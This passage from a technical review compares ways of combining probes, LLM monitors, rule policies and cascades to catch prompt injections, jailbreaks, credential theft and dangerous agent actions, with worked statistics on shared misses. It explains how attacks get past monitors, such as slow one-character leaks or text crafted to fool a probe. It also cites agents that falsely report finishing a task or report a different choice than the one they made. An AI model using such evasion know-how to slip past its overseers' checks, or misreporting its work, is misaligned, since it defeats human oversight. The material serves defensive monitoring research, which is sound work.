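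If the operator can tolerate only 20 false alarms, the any-fires rule needs stricter thresholds. Dividing the 20 among the detectors keeps the total within the limit, but makes the thresholds stricter than necessary when the detectors' false alarms overlap. A better method puts the scores on a common scale by converting each one to the share of harmless calibration runs that score at least as high. The smallest of a run's shares becomes its combined score, and the evaluator uses a second set of harmless runs to set a single cut-off for that score.

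Kale and Vishwanath recommend reporting how many successful attacks a monitor stops at a fixed false-alarm budget. The budget has to be measured on suitable harmless data, because a comparison between detectors is fair only for the traffic used to match their false-alarm rates. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a study of jailbreak detection at Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set their probe and their LLM classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of ordinary user chats, but the probe flagged a larger share of harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

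### An any-fires hybrid against credential theft

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, applied the any-fires rule to injections that make an agent reveal passwords or API keys. A probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. If the probe doesn't fire, the model replies, and a scanner searches the reply for decoy credentials planted in the prompt. A third detector keeps a running total of the secret information leaked during the conversation.

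If the prompt shows m real credentials and k decoys, and the attacker picks one at random, the chance of catching the theft is

(k / (m + k)) · (1 − β),

where β is the scanner's miss rate. With one real credential, four decoys and a 1% miss rate, that is 79%. An attacker who can tell which credential is real never touches a decoy, and the chance falls to zero.

The running count is meant to catch attackers who extract a secret slowly, perhaps one character per reply. For each turn of the conversation, a small model estimates how closely the reply fits the true secrets compared with 16 false sets. Each turn can add at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, to the count. The system blocks the conversation when the total reaches 10 bits, so it needs at least three turns to react.

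Chauhan and Revankar tested the count on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with 4 to 8 leaking turns. It detected 90% of the conversations and made no false blocks, while a safety classifier that judged each turn separately detected 12%. The conversations the count missed leaked early and ended before the total reached the limit.

A separate test used single-turn attacks from public benchmarks and 1,000 harmless prompts.

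| System | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| Everything except the probe | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
| Full system | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

The full system catches 6 percentage points more attacks than the probe, with about three more false alarms in 1,000. The probe's catch rate at a 1.8% false-alarm rate isn't reported, so the gain at equal false-alarm rates could be smaller. If the thresholds were the same in every row, the other detectors caught half of the attacks that the probe missed, compared with 71% of all attacks, so they were more likely to miss an attack if the probe missed it too. With the 10-bit limit, the running count can't have contributed, because no single turn could reach that limit.

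These are small laboratory tests, and Chauhan and Revankar call the results preliminary. The decoy scanner and the running count ignore the arguments of tool calls. In the email assistant, they would miss a password that the agent sent in the body of an email with `send_email`, which is the most likely route for a theft.

### Weighted scores

Counting votes ignores how high each score was and treats a precise detector like an imprecise one. A weighted sum avoids both problems:

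z = b + w_M s_M + w_P P + w_A s_A,

where s_M and s_A are the scores of the monitor and the probe, the w's are weights, and an alarm follows if z reaches a threshold.

Weights help even when the inputs are plain alarms. In the invented test, if the policy has a weight of 2, the monitor and the probe have a weight of 1 each, and the threshold is 2, the hybrid fires when the policy fires or when both the monitor and the probe fire. It catches 110 + 40 = 150 attacks with 10 to 16 false alarms, which is more attacks and fewer false alarms than the monitor alone. The gain would probably shrink on new runs, because these weights were chosen after seeing the results.

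Logistic regression learns the weights from labelled runs, in the same way that it learns a probe. The usual mistake is to feed it the probe's scores on the runs that trained the probe. These are unrealistically good, so the regression trusts the probe too much. Out-of-fold scores avoid this:

1. Divide the training runs into five groups, or folds, and keep all runs with the same attacker goal in one fold.
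2. Train the probe on four folds and score the fifth. Repeat until every run has a score from a probe that never saw it.
3. Fit the regression on these scores together with the monitor's scores and the policy's verdicts.
4. Retrain the probe on all the training runs, set the threshold for z on separate harmless runs, and test once.

If the developer wrote the monitor's prompt or the policy's rules while looking at the same runs, the scores from that monitor or policy are also inflated, and splitting the runs into folds doesn't correct this.

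With enough data, using a separate set for each step is simpler. *Phantom Merge* (2026), a study of agents that choose one option and report another, used 393 cases to fit a probe, 289 to calibrate the scores, and 288 to fit the combination and choose thresholds. It then kept everything fixed for the test. When the second score was unavailable, the system used the probe's calibrated score alone. An attack detector also needs a rule for missing scores, since a monitor sometimes refuses to answer.

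*Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) uses the same two-stage design to detect machine-written Korean text. Five small regressions each handle one group of features, and another regression combines their five probabilities. The design avoids fitting one regression to all 47 features because, according to the paper, the different kinds of signal could interfere with each other.

A plain average needs no fitting, but it works only if the scores have similar scales. If a probe's scores range from 0.01 to 0.99 and a monitor's from 0.4 to 0.6, the average almost always follows the probe.

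Published gains from weighting are often smaller than they first appear. *Grounding Probes* (2026) combined a probe with a text detector to find unsupported statements in model answers. The blend reached an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.864 for the text detector alone and 0.894 for the probe alone, so the gain over the better component was 0.030 rather than 0.060. On F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of alarms that are genuine, the blend beat the text detector by 0.028, of which 0.016 came from choosing the weight instead of using equal weights.

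*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to detect agents that wrongly claimed to have finished a task. A 75/25 weighted average of a simple text classifier and an LLM judge raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855. Among the 10% of runs with the highest scores, the range that matters to reviewers, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the best version of the judge found 13%.

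Cunningham and colleagues tested weighted pairs of detectors on about 7,000 attempts by human testers to get information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. At equal refusal rates, the probe combined with a small LLM classifier let fewer attacks through than either alone. This pair also beat a pair of LLM classifiers, whose scores were more alike. They chose each pair's weight on the test set, which favours the pairs over the single detectors. Equal weights did almost as well for the winning pair, so the bias in its result is probably small.

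The scores in a weighted sum can also come from a single source. *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) computed two scores from the same activations, one from a trained classifier and one from the distance to normal harmless activity. The combination caught 81.1% of attacks at a 0.70% false-alarm rate when the attack methods were new to the classifier, and more than half of the attacks for each of 40 methods. An alarm indicates that the agent was exposed to an attack, not that it carried the attack out. An attack that leaves the activations looking normal would get past both scores, which is a reason to add a policy or a monitor.

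A serious disadvantage of a weighted sum is that low scores from the monitor and the probe can outweigh a policy violation, so the alarm may not sound for a call that the operator has forbidden outright.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap detector decides which cases a costlier one examines. The simplest version raises an alarm if

s_1 ≥ τ_1 and s_2 ≥ τ_2,

where s_1 is the cheap score and s_2 the costly one. This is the all-fire rule with a low first threshold. If the two stages cost c_1 and c_2 per case, and the first sends on a share q, the average cost is c_1 + q·c_2. The cascade can't catch an attack that the first stage clears, so τ_1 should be low enough to pass nearly all attacks, even if many harmless cases pass with them.

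*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used a different rule. The aim was to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice, rather than attacks. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored every conversation. The system then sent the k% of conversations with scores closest to the median to an LLM, and averaged the LLM's score with the probe's. The other conversations kept the probe's score.

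The probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the best LLM caught 55%. The cascade matched some LLM monitors with a third to a half of the compute. For example, sending 40% of cases to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as sending it all of them. Combining the probe with a much weaker 1B model also worked better than either alone. But no cascade beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, so compared with that model, cascades only saved compute.

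McKenzie and colleagues measured these gains in AUROC, not at a strict threshold. Their routing rule also relies on test sets in which half the cases are high-stakes, which puts the median score near the border between the two classes. In an agent's live traffic, almost every run is harmless, so the median lies among ordinary runs and the rule would send the LLM the wrong cases. An operator should instead send the LLM the runs that score near the alarm threshold.

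Google's version does this. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built a detector for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. It has two thresholds on the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ τ_1, clear the prompt;
- if τ_1 < s < τ_2, let an LLM decide;
- if s ≥ τ_2, flag the prompt.

The probe can raise an alarm by itself. This saves LLM calls on obvious attacks, but no second stage corrects the probe's most confident false alarms.

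Kramár and colleagues compared systems by a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The error was 2.64% for the chosen probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either, and cascades could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars are large and overlap for most settings, and the plotted results come from trying thresholds on the test data.

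Sending Flash more prompts than the optimal number increased the error, probably because each detector was better on some attacks. The probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks that another LLM had disguised as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. If every prompt went to Flash, its answer would therefore replace the probe's even in cases where the probe is more often right.

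Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade used two LLM classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second. The first classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second. If compute is proportional to size, the cascade used 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so shrinking the second stage further would have saved little.

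They then replaced the first stage with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run. The probe sends on conversations above a low threshold, and the system makes the final decision with

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier,

so the probe's score counts again after the second stage has run. In a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which the system scored conversations without acting on them, the probe sent on 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%. The second stage thus cleared about 99% of what it received. Computing costs were about an eighth of the earlier cascade's, and a fortieth of those of a single LLM classifier that read everything.

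The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Human testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier cascade. At the earlier rate, testers would find 1.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none almost half the time. The two systems also guarded different models. The results support a large saving without a visible loss of protection, but they don't clearly show that protection improved.

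None of these three cascades monitors an agent's tool calls. In an agent, the first stage runs at every step, and delays accumulate over a run just as false alarms do. If each step has an independent 5.5% chance of going to the second stage, 43% of ten-step runs will wait for that stage at least once.

### A policy that blocks while other signals escalate

Operators can also give the detectors different powers:

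- if P = 1, block the call;
- otherwise, if the monitor or the probe fires, send the call to a reviewer;
- otherwise, allow it.

In the invented test, this rule blocks 110 attacked runs and 10 harmless ones, and sends 70 attacked and 34 harmless runs to review. It detects the same runs as any-fires but stops only 10 harmless tasks outright. The reviewer determines how many of the 70 attacks sent to review are prevented, so an evaluator should count them separately and not assume that the reviewer stops them all.

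*NEXUS* (2026) uses this division of labour. A critical rule violation blocks the agent's plan regardless of the learned risk score, and the score handles borderline cases. Using the score to move some plans from "ask for confirmation" to "block" improved the choice among four responses by 27.3 percentage points. On synthetic test data, the system let through six plans it should have blocked, and the rules had found little or nothing in all six. An LLM judge might have helped with these. *StepShield* (2026) includes a hybrid in which rules settle the clear steps and an LLM judges the uncertain ones.

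Adding an LLM judge to the rules in *AgentTrust* cut missed attacks from 6.4% to 0.3% but raised false alarms from 2.1% to 4.8%. The rules have no threshold to loosen, so the fair comparison would be with the judge alone at the same false-alarm rate. The median delay rose only from 2 to 8.6 milliseconds, but that figure includes actions the rules blocked at once. The judge took about 1.6 seconds on each of the other actions, which would make up nearly all actions in ordinary use. A proposed remedy is to let the judge escalate only when the rules are inconclusive.

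The roles can also be reversed, so that the LLM may only cancel a policy's alarms. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) has an LLM turn the user's request into a plan, called an intent graph, before the agent reads any outside text. The graph lists the tools the task needs, some permitted arguments and sometimes the order of the calls. Ordinary code then checks each call against the graph in about 6 microseconds, and a reasoning model examines only the flagged calls. Like AlignmentCheck, this model doesn't receive tool outputs.

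Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs on 76 held-out tasks. Without a defence, 45.7% of attacks succeeded. The version without ordering rules, which also let the agent read the user's own data freely, lowered this to 5.3% but flagged 27.6% of harmless tasks. Adding the reasoning model cut the flagged tasks to 21.1% and took a median of 3.6 seconds per examined call. The model cleared seven of 28 flagged harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones. Attack success stayed at 5.3% because the model can only cancel alarms, so it can't catch attacks the policy missed.

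Flagging a fifth of harmless tasks is still far too much for most operators. AgentDojo's own tool filter, in which an LLM selects the tools before the agent starts, allowed 6.5% of attacks to succeed and didn't reduce the share of harmless tasks completed. The comparison is imperfect because the filter's figures come from complete runs, while replay figures are based on the assumption that a blocked agent gives up. Shavit also tried a newer agent, GPT-5.2, which obeyed none of 20 injections even without a defence, so the hybrid couldn't lower attack success any further.

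One signal can also change the agent's behaviour instead of raising an alarm. In auto mode, a feature that lets Claude act with fewer approval prompts, Anthropic scans tool outputs for injections before the agent reads them. If an output looks suspicious, the scan adds a warning to keep to the user's request. A transcript classifier then checks each action before it runs. Recorded runs can't be used to measure the value of combining such a warning with a classifier, because the warning changes what the agent does next.

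### How a second score can lower detection

Shavit also tested whether the policy's results could improve a different detector that learns a user's normal behaviour from past sessions. It tracks which tools the user's agent calls, how varied the arguments are and how the calls are timed. In the combined version, it also receives the average, trend and variance of an alignment score, which is high for calls that fit the plan and low for flagged ones.

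The sessions were synthetic, built from AgentDojo office tasks for twelve imaginary users. In a "splice", another person takes over the session; in a "drift", behaviour changes gradually; and in a "hijack", an injection causes some of the calls. The table gives catch rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, counted per call.

| Detector | Splice | Drift | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own verdict | 5.3% | 5.0% | 76.2% |
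| Behaviour detector | 24.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Behaviour detector with alignment score | 19.5% | 9.1% | 12.1% |

The alignment score reduced detection of splices by 4.7 points and of drift by 3.6. An intruder's requests produce their own plans, and the intruder's calls fit those plans, so the score contains no evidence of the takeover.

A useless input can still do damage because of how this detector measures unusual behaviour. If the features are uncorrelated, it adds up their squared deviations from normal:

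D² = Σ_j (x_j − μ_j)² / σ_j²,

where x_j is the current value of feature j, and μ_j and σ_j are its usual mean and spread. Every feature adds to the total, whether or not it helps to identify an attack. Harmless sessions contain calls that the policy wrongly flags, and these probably push some harmless totals up. The threshold then has to rise to keep false alarms at 5%, and real takeovers fall below it. Logistic regression could learn to give the alignment score a weight near zero, but this detector learns only from harmless sessions and never finds out which features matter.

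On hijacks, the score added 4.9 points, but the policy alone was already at 76.2%. An operator who replaced the policy's verdict with the combined detector would lose most of that. The added score made no measurable difference on the hijacked calls that the policy had allowed, where a second detector would be useful, though there were only 59 such calls.

A simpler method, which carries the policy's strongest recent flag forward over ten calls instead of adding the three statistics, did slightly better. It raised the behaviour detector's catch rate by 2.6 points on splices and 2.0 points on drift.

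## Measuring whether detectors miss the same attacks

A second detector helps only with attacks that the first one misses. To find those attacks, the evaluator runs both detectors on the same attacked runs at fixed thresholds and counts the four possible outcomes. The counts for the monitor and the policy in the invented test of 200 attacks are as follows.

| | Policy catches | Policy misses | Total |
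|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor catches | 74 | 56 | 130 |
| Monitor misses | 36 | 34 | 70 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The policy catches 36 attacks that the monitor misses. The probe also catches 14 of those, so the policy has 22 unique catches, meaning attacks that no other detector in the set catches. The monitor has 16 unique catches and the probe has 14. If an operator removes one detector from an any-fires hybrid and leaves the other thresholds unchanged, the hybrid loses exactly that detector's unique catches.

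The joint miss rate is the share of attacked runs that every detector misses. It is 34/200 = 17% for the monitor and the policy, and 20/200 = 10% for all three detectors. A hybrid that raises an alert when any of its detectors fires catches all the other attacked runs.

Joint miss rates, like catch rates, are comparable only at the same combined false-alarm rate. Overlap in false alarms on harmless runs is also worth measuring. Unlike overlap in misses, it helps a hybrid that fires when any detector fires, because false alarms on the same runs stop fewer tasks than false alarms on different runs.

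### Joint misses compared with chance

If detectors miss attacks independently, their joint miss rate is the product of their separate miss rates. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much this assumption matters, using the example of ten safety mechanisms that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided, in which case nine of them would add no protection.

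In the invented test, the monitor misses 35% of attacks, the policy 45% and the probe 41%. Independent detectors with these rates would jointly miss

200 × 0.35 × 0.45 × 0.41 = 12.9 attacks,

and the three detectors actually miss 20. The ratio of observed to expected joint misses is 1.55. Its possible range depends on the miss rates, which makes it hard to compare between tests. For two detectors, it can't exceed 1 divided by the larger miss rate, so it can reach 100 if both miss 1% of attacks but only 2 if both miss half.

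The correlation φ (phi) has a fixed scale. Let a be the number of attacks that both detectors catch, d the number that both miss, and b and c the numbers that only one of them catches. Then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

For the monitor and the policy, this is (74 × 34 − 56 × 36) / √(130 × 70 × 110 × 90) = 0.05. A value of 0 means the detectors miss attacks independently, and a positive value means they miss the same ones more often than chance would predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the link to the joint miss rate as

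P_joint = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates.

Two detectors with different miss rates can't reach φ = 1. The policy misses 90 attacks and the monitor 70, so they must disagree on at least 20. With p₁ as the smaller miss rate, the maximum is

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

| Pair | Joint misses | Expected if independent | Ratio | φ | φ_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
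| Monitor and policy | 34 | 31.5 | 1.08 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Monitor and probe | 42 | 28.7 | 1.46 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Policy and probe | 36 | 36.9 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.92 |

The monitor and the probe overlap most. The policy and the probe have the lowest φ, but two more attacks get past both of them than get past both the policy and the monitor, because the probe is weaker than the monitor. If these two pairs raise equally many false alarms, an operator who picked the pair with the lowest φ would pick the wrong one here.

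### How many independent detectors a set is worth

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, converts the joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent detectors, all with the same miss rate, that would have the same joint miss rate as the real set. The common miss rate g is the geometric mean of the real ones:

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g), where g = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k)^(1/k).

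For the three invented detectors, g = (0.35 × 0.45 × 0.41)^(1/3) = 0.401, so

n = ln(0.10) / ln(0.401) = 2.52.

Three independent detectors would score 3. If all the misses of the best detector were also misses of the others, the score would fall to its floor,

ln(p_min) / ln(g) = ln(0.35) / ln(0.401) = 1.15,

where p_min is the lowest of the miss rates. The floor is 1 only when all the miss rates are equal, and it rises as they move apart. The example's score is 74% of the way from the floor to 3. For pairs, the monitor and the probe score 1.61, the monitor and the policy 1.92, and the policy and the probe 2.03. A score above the number of detectors means that they miss fewer attacks together than independent ones would.

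This number is useful only alongside the joint miss rate, because it doesn't measure how good the detectors are. Three independent detectors that each miss 90% of attacks also score 3, and together they still miss 73%.

### Rules and language-model judges on the same actions

Yang applied these measures to 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as shell commands and code. Of these, 560 were labeled as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow, and 180 as actions that needed only a warning. Yang left the last group out of the error rates. The detectors were the 174 text patterns of AgentTrust's rule engine, which Yang also developed, and four LLM judges. Each judge could answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", with "review" passing the action to a person.

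The detectors received only the proposed action, without the conversation or the tool outputs that led to it, so the test's judges had much less evidence than a transcript monitor has. The test assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, so it covers the last check before a call runs.

Two of the judges each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, there would be about six actions that both missed, but there were 29. The rules missed 75 actions, and one of those judges also missed seven of them, compared with the eight expected if the misses were independent.

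These counts treat "review" as a catch. The next table treats it as a miss, which is right if nobody is available to do the review.

| Combination | Equivalent layers | Floor | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (6 pairs) | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 | 0.33 to 0.60 |
| Rules and one judge (4 pairs) | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | – |

The rules combined with any single judge missed between 7 and 14 dangerous actions, while the four judges together missed 19. Yang reports false alarms separately and doesn't equalise them between the combinations, so part of this difference could arise because the combinations with the rules raised more false alarms. False alarms don't obviously explain the values of φ, which showed a significant correlation for all six pairs of judges but for none of the four pairs of a judge and the rules.

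A judge from a different company didn't help much. Three of the four judges were Claude models. Yang later added a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections of actions, and it scored 1.26 to 1.34 when paired with the other judges and 1.83 when paired with the rules. The finding that rules and judges don't overlap is also limited. Yang set out to show that they were independent but couldn't, because most pairs had too few joint misses to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

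### What each detector added

All four judges missed the same 19 dangerous actions, and the rules caught 17 of them. To compare the rules with a fourth judge, Yang took each possible set of three judges and counted how many of their shared misses each extra detector would catch. Depending on the set, the rules caught 17 to 28 and the fourth judge caught 0 to 13.

A detector's accuracy when used alone was a poor predictor of these gains. Yang tested an additional pack of rules for cloud services, which lowered the rule engine's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught none of the actions that any set of three judges had missed. The pack had most of its effect in the cloud-related collection, where all four judges already caught every action that it newly caught. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, yet it added two or three catches to each set of judges.

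### Where the rules were weaker

The evidence for combining rules with judges is weaker on data that wasn't used to develop the rules. The rule engine's developers had tuned it on one of the three collections and patched it after finding misses in another. The third, external collection covers areas such as cloud credentials and databases, which the standard rules don't target. The rules missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions (53%) in that collection.

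In that collection, the rules paired with one judge scored 1.75 to 2.05 equivalent layers. These scores are similar to the earlier ones, but the floors were now 1.54 to 1.73 because the rules missed many more attacks than the judges did. Pairs of judges scored 1.26 to 1.62, with floors of 1.07 to 1.31, and 87 actions are too few to show a difference between the two kinds of pair. Counting "review" as a catch, each judge caught 43 to 45 of the 46 actions that the rules missed.

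Yang also tested code snippets from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark by another team. On the 558 snippets that all the judges in this test had scored, the rules missed 431 and each judge missed between 336 and 407. Pairs of the rules and one judge scored 43 to 49% of the way from the floor to independence, compared with 86 to 110% in the main test. Pairs of judges scored 11 to 19%, so a judge still paired better with the rules than with another judge, but by a smaller margin.

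None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the detectors. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can write a command that matches none of them and use the same text to try to mislead the judges. The low correlation between rules and judges was measured on a fixed collection of actions, so it can't show how hard it would be to find an action that gets past both.

### Escalations and changing models

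One of Yang's judges, recorded as GPT-5.5, answered "review" on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than the others. If "review" counts as a catch, this judge missed 1.4% of the actions, the lowest rate of the four. If it counts as a miss, the judge missed 9.8%, still the lowest rate but only slightly below the next judge's 10.9%. Adding this judge to the other three gained 21 catches when "review" counted as a catch and 13 when it counted as a miss. The number of actions that only the rules caught was 3 in the first case and 17 in the second.

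Yang lists five conclusions as reversing with this choice, each time in favour of the judge that escalated most, though some changed in size more than direction. For example, an apparent advantage from mixing vendors shrank by half. The choice still matters, because the correct way to count depends on whether a person will review the escalated action in time and decide correctly. An evaluator who doesn't know whether that will happen should report the results both ways.

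The model used as a judge can also change during a test. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field in the response that names the model. The switch affected 79% of the dangerous actions in the external collection and 32% in the collection used for tuning, so a difference in results between the collections could have come from the change of model. Yang had planned to keep only the answers from the more common version, but dropped this plan because it would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions.

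To check the results, Yang ran the three Claude judges again with their versions fixed. Individual error rates changed a lot. The Sonnet judge, an older version this time, missed 21 dangerous actions instead of 95 but raised 76 false alarms instead of 4. The overlap hardly changed, with 1.20 to 1.37 equivalent layers for two judges and 1.88 to 2.18 for the rules and one judge. An operator would still have to measure the joint miss rate again after such a change, because it also depends on the individual error rates.

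### Why separately built detectors fail together

Engineers ran into this problem before language models existed. In multi-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's output. The method relies on the programs failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, all from one specification. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, then ran each program on a million random inputs.

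Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs, but some inputs caused as many as eight programs to fail at once. Joint failures were far more common than expected by chance, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They attributed this to people making similar mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem even when they work alone. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misstating what Knight and Leveson had done.

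The same effect needs no contact between detectors. Let m₁(x) and m₂(x) be the chances that two detectors miss attack x, and suppose that for any given attack, one detector's miss doesn't affect the other's. Averaging over all attacks gives

P_joint = E[m₁(x) m₂(x)] = p₁p₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂).

The covariance is positive if the attacks that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other. Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy, and each detector misses 5% of these. The other 10% are hard, and each detector misses 60% of those. Each detector then misses 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 10.5% of all attacks. Independence would predict a joint miss rate of 1.1%, but the actual rate is

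0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.60² = 3.8%.

The two judges that each missed 59 actions also had miss rates of 10.5%, and their joint miss rate was 5.2%. Differences in how hard the attacks are to detect could plausibly explain much of this overlap, but we can't tell how much from the invented proportions. If the attacks that are hard for one detector are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair does better than independence predicts. A policy and a monitor may come close to this, since a policy that checks recipients against a list of addresses can catch a strange one even if the email is persuasive.

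Yang estimated the effect of difficulty by scoring each action on how many other detectors missed it, then comparing joint misses among actions with similar scores. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which detectors produced the score and how Yang counted "review". The rest doesn't prove that the judges share a flaw, because the difficulty score is imprecise. Yang also tested whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, caused the joint misses. Two judges missed disguised commands together less often than they missed other actions together, although there were few such cases.

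Alotaibi and Ahmed had a better measure of difficulty, because they could run the attacks without any defence. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, using jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests. One was a guard model, a language model that Meta had trained to recognise harmful text. The others included two activation probes, a filter for improbable strings of text, and a system prompt that encouraged refusal. They counted a miss when the attack produced a harmful answer.

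An attack program searched for a working prompt against each safeguard separately. Pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, which stopped nearly everything, had φ values between 0.49 and 0.65. Two separate searches against the model with no safeguard had a similar average φ, 0.62, so the high values alone don't show that the safeguards share a serious weakness. After Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard, the average φ between pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the drop was only 34%.

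A hard attack that gets through is a miss whatever the reason, but the reason matters when an operator chooses which detector to add. If two judges miss the same actions because those actions look harmless as text, a third judge will probably miss them too, so a detector that uses different information is a better choice.

### Overlap depends on what the attacker faces

The correlations from separate searches apply to harmful requests rather than individual prompts, since each safeguard faced a different prompt for the same request. They show which goals an attacker can reach past each safeguard. An operator who runs both needs to know whether a single prompt gets past both. The two-by-two table shows this only if both detectors score the same prompt or agent run.

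Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested all the safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts. The improbable-text filter and one of the probes had a φ of exactly 1. Neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on the model's own answers, and their "misses" were the attacks that would have worked without them. This φ doesn't show whether filters and probes detect similar attacks. To recognise such cases, an evaluator should report how often each detector fires and include the undefended agent in the comparison.

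Neither table can be used to predict how often attacks succeed when they target all the safeguards at once. With the guard model excluded, 47% of the harmful requests got past all six remaining safeguards when the attack program searched against each one separately. When it searched against the six together, 57% got through. The best of the six alone had allowed 65%, so combining them lowered the attack success rate by 8 percentage points, not the 18 expected from the separate searches.

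Testing the safeguards separately also underestimated how often harmless requests would be refused. In the separate tests, at least one of the seven safeguards caused a refusal on 60% of the harmless requests in a deliberately difficult set, but running all seven together caused refusals on 83%. Two of the safeguards changed what the model received, which led to refusals that no safeguard had caused by itself. Detectors that only read a run and raise alarms don't interfere with each other in this way, but the guard, probe or policy in a real hybrid may warn the agent or block a call. The final test should therefore run the complete system.

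### Why diversity scores predict the gain poorly

In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten of the many scores proposed for how much a set of classifiers differ, including the correlation φ. Their results made them doubt that such scores are useful for building real systems.

One reason is that many scores treat catches and misses as interchangeable. In the invented example below, each pair of detectors sees 100 attacks.

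| | Both catch | Only one catches | Both miss | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong detectors | 80 | 20 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Two weak detectors | 0 | 20 | 80 | −0.11 |

The pairs have the same φ and disagree equally often, but an any-fires rule catches every attack with the strong pair and only 20 with the weak one. Kuncheva and Whitaker give a similar example with three classifiers and a majority vote. The vote is always right if two classifiers are always right and the third is always wrong, and it is always wrong if those roles are reversed. A diversity score based on entropy is at its maximum in both cases.

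The scores most closely tied to errors work best. Shipp and Kuncheva studied ten diversity scores and ten ways of combining classifiers, and found that only two scores had a reasonable correlation with the results of some combinations. One was the "double fault", which is a pair's joint miss rate if all the cases are attacks. The other measured how unevenly difficulty was spread over the cases. Shipp and Kuncheva weren't surprised, because both scores are indirectly related to the combination's accuracy. For the 24 code monitors that Jha tested, the rank correlation between a pair's agreement and its gain over the better monitor was only 0.05.

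A low φ can still help decide which pairs to test first, especially if the detectors are about equally accurate. The decision to deploy a pair should be based on its gain at an equal number of false alarms.

### Unique catches by attack type

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) found that text patterns caught 95 to 100% of injections with obvious signs, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or an attacker's web address, but about 35 to 45% of subtle injections that read like ordinary task requests. A second detector could raise the share caught by at most five percentage points for the obvious attacks and by up to about 55 to 65 points for the subtle ones.

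The evaluator also needs to check why a detector gets credit for a catch. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested simulated chatbots with different defences. A chatbot with only usage limits seemed protected against leaks of sensitive information because its rate limit cut off the test before the step that caused the leak, but a slower attacker would have succeeded.

An attacker who targets one detector can change which detector is worth adding. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe caught every plain injection, so a text classifier added nothing. The researchers then added text optimised to fool the probe, which left the classifier almost unaffected. At least an eighth of all attacks were then ones that the classifier caught and the probe missed or might have missed.

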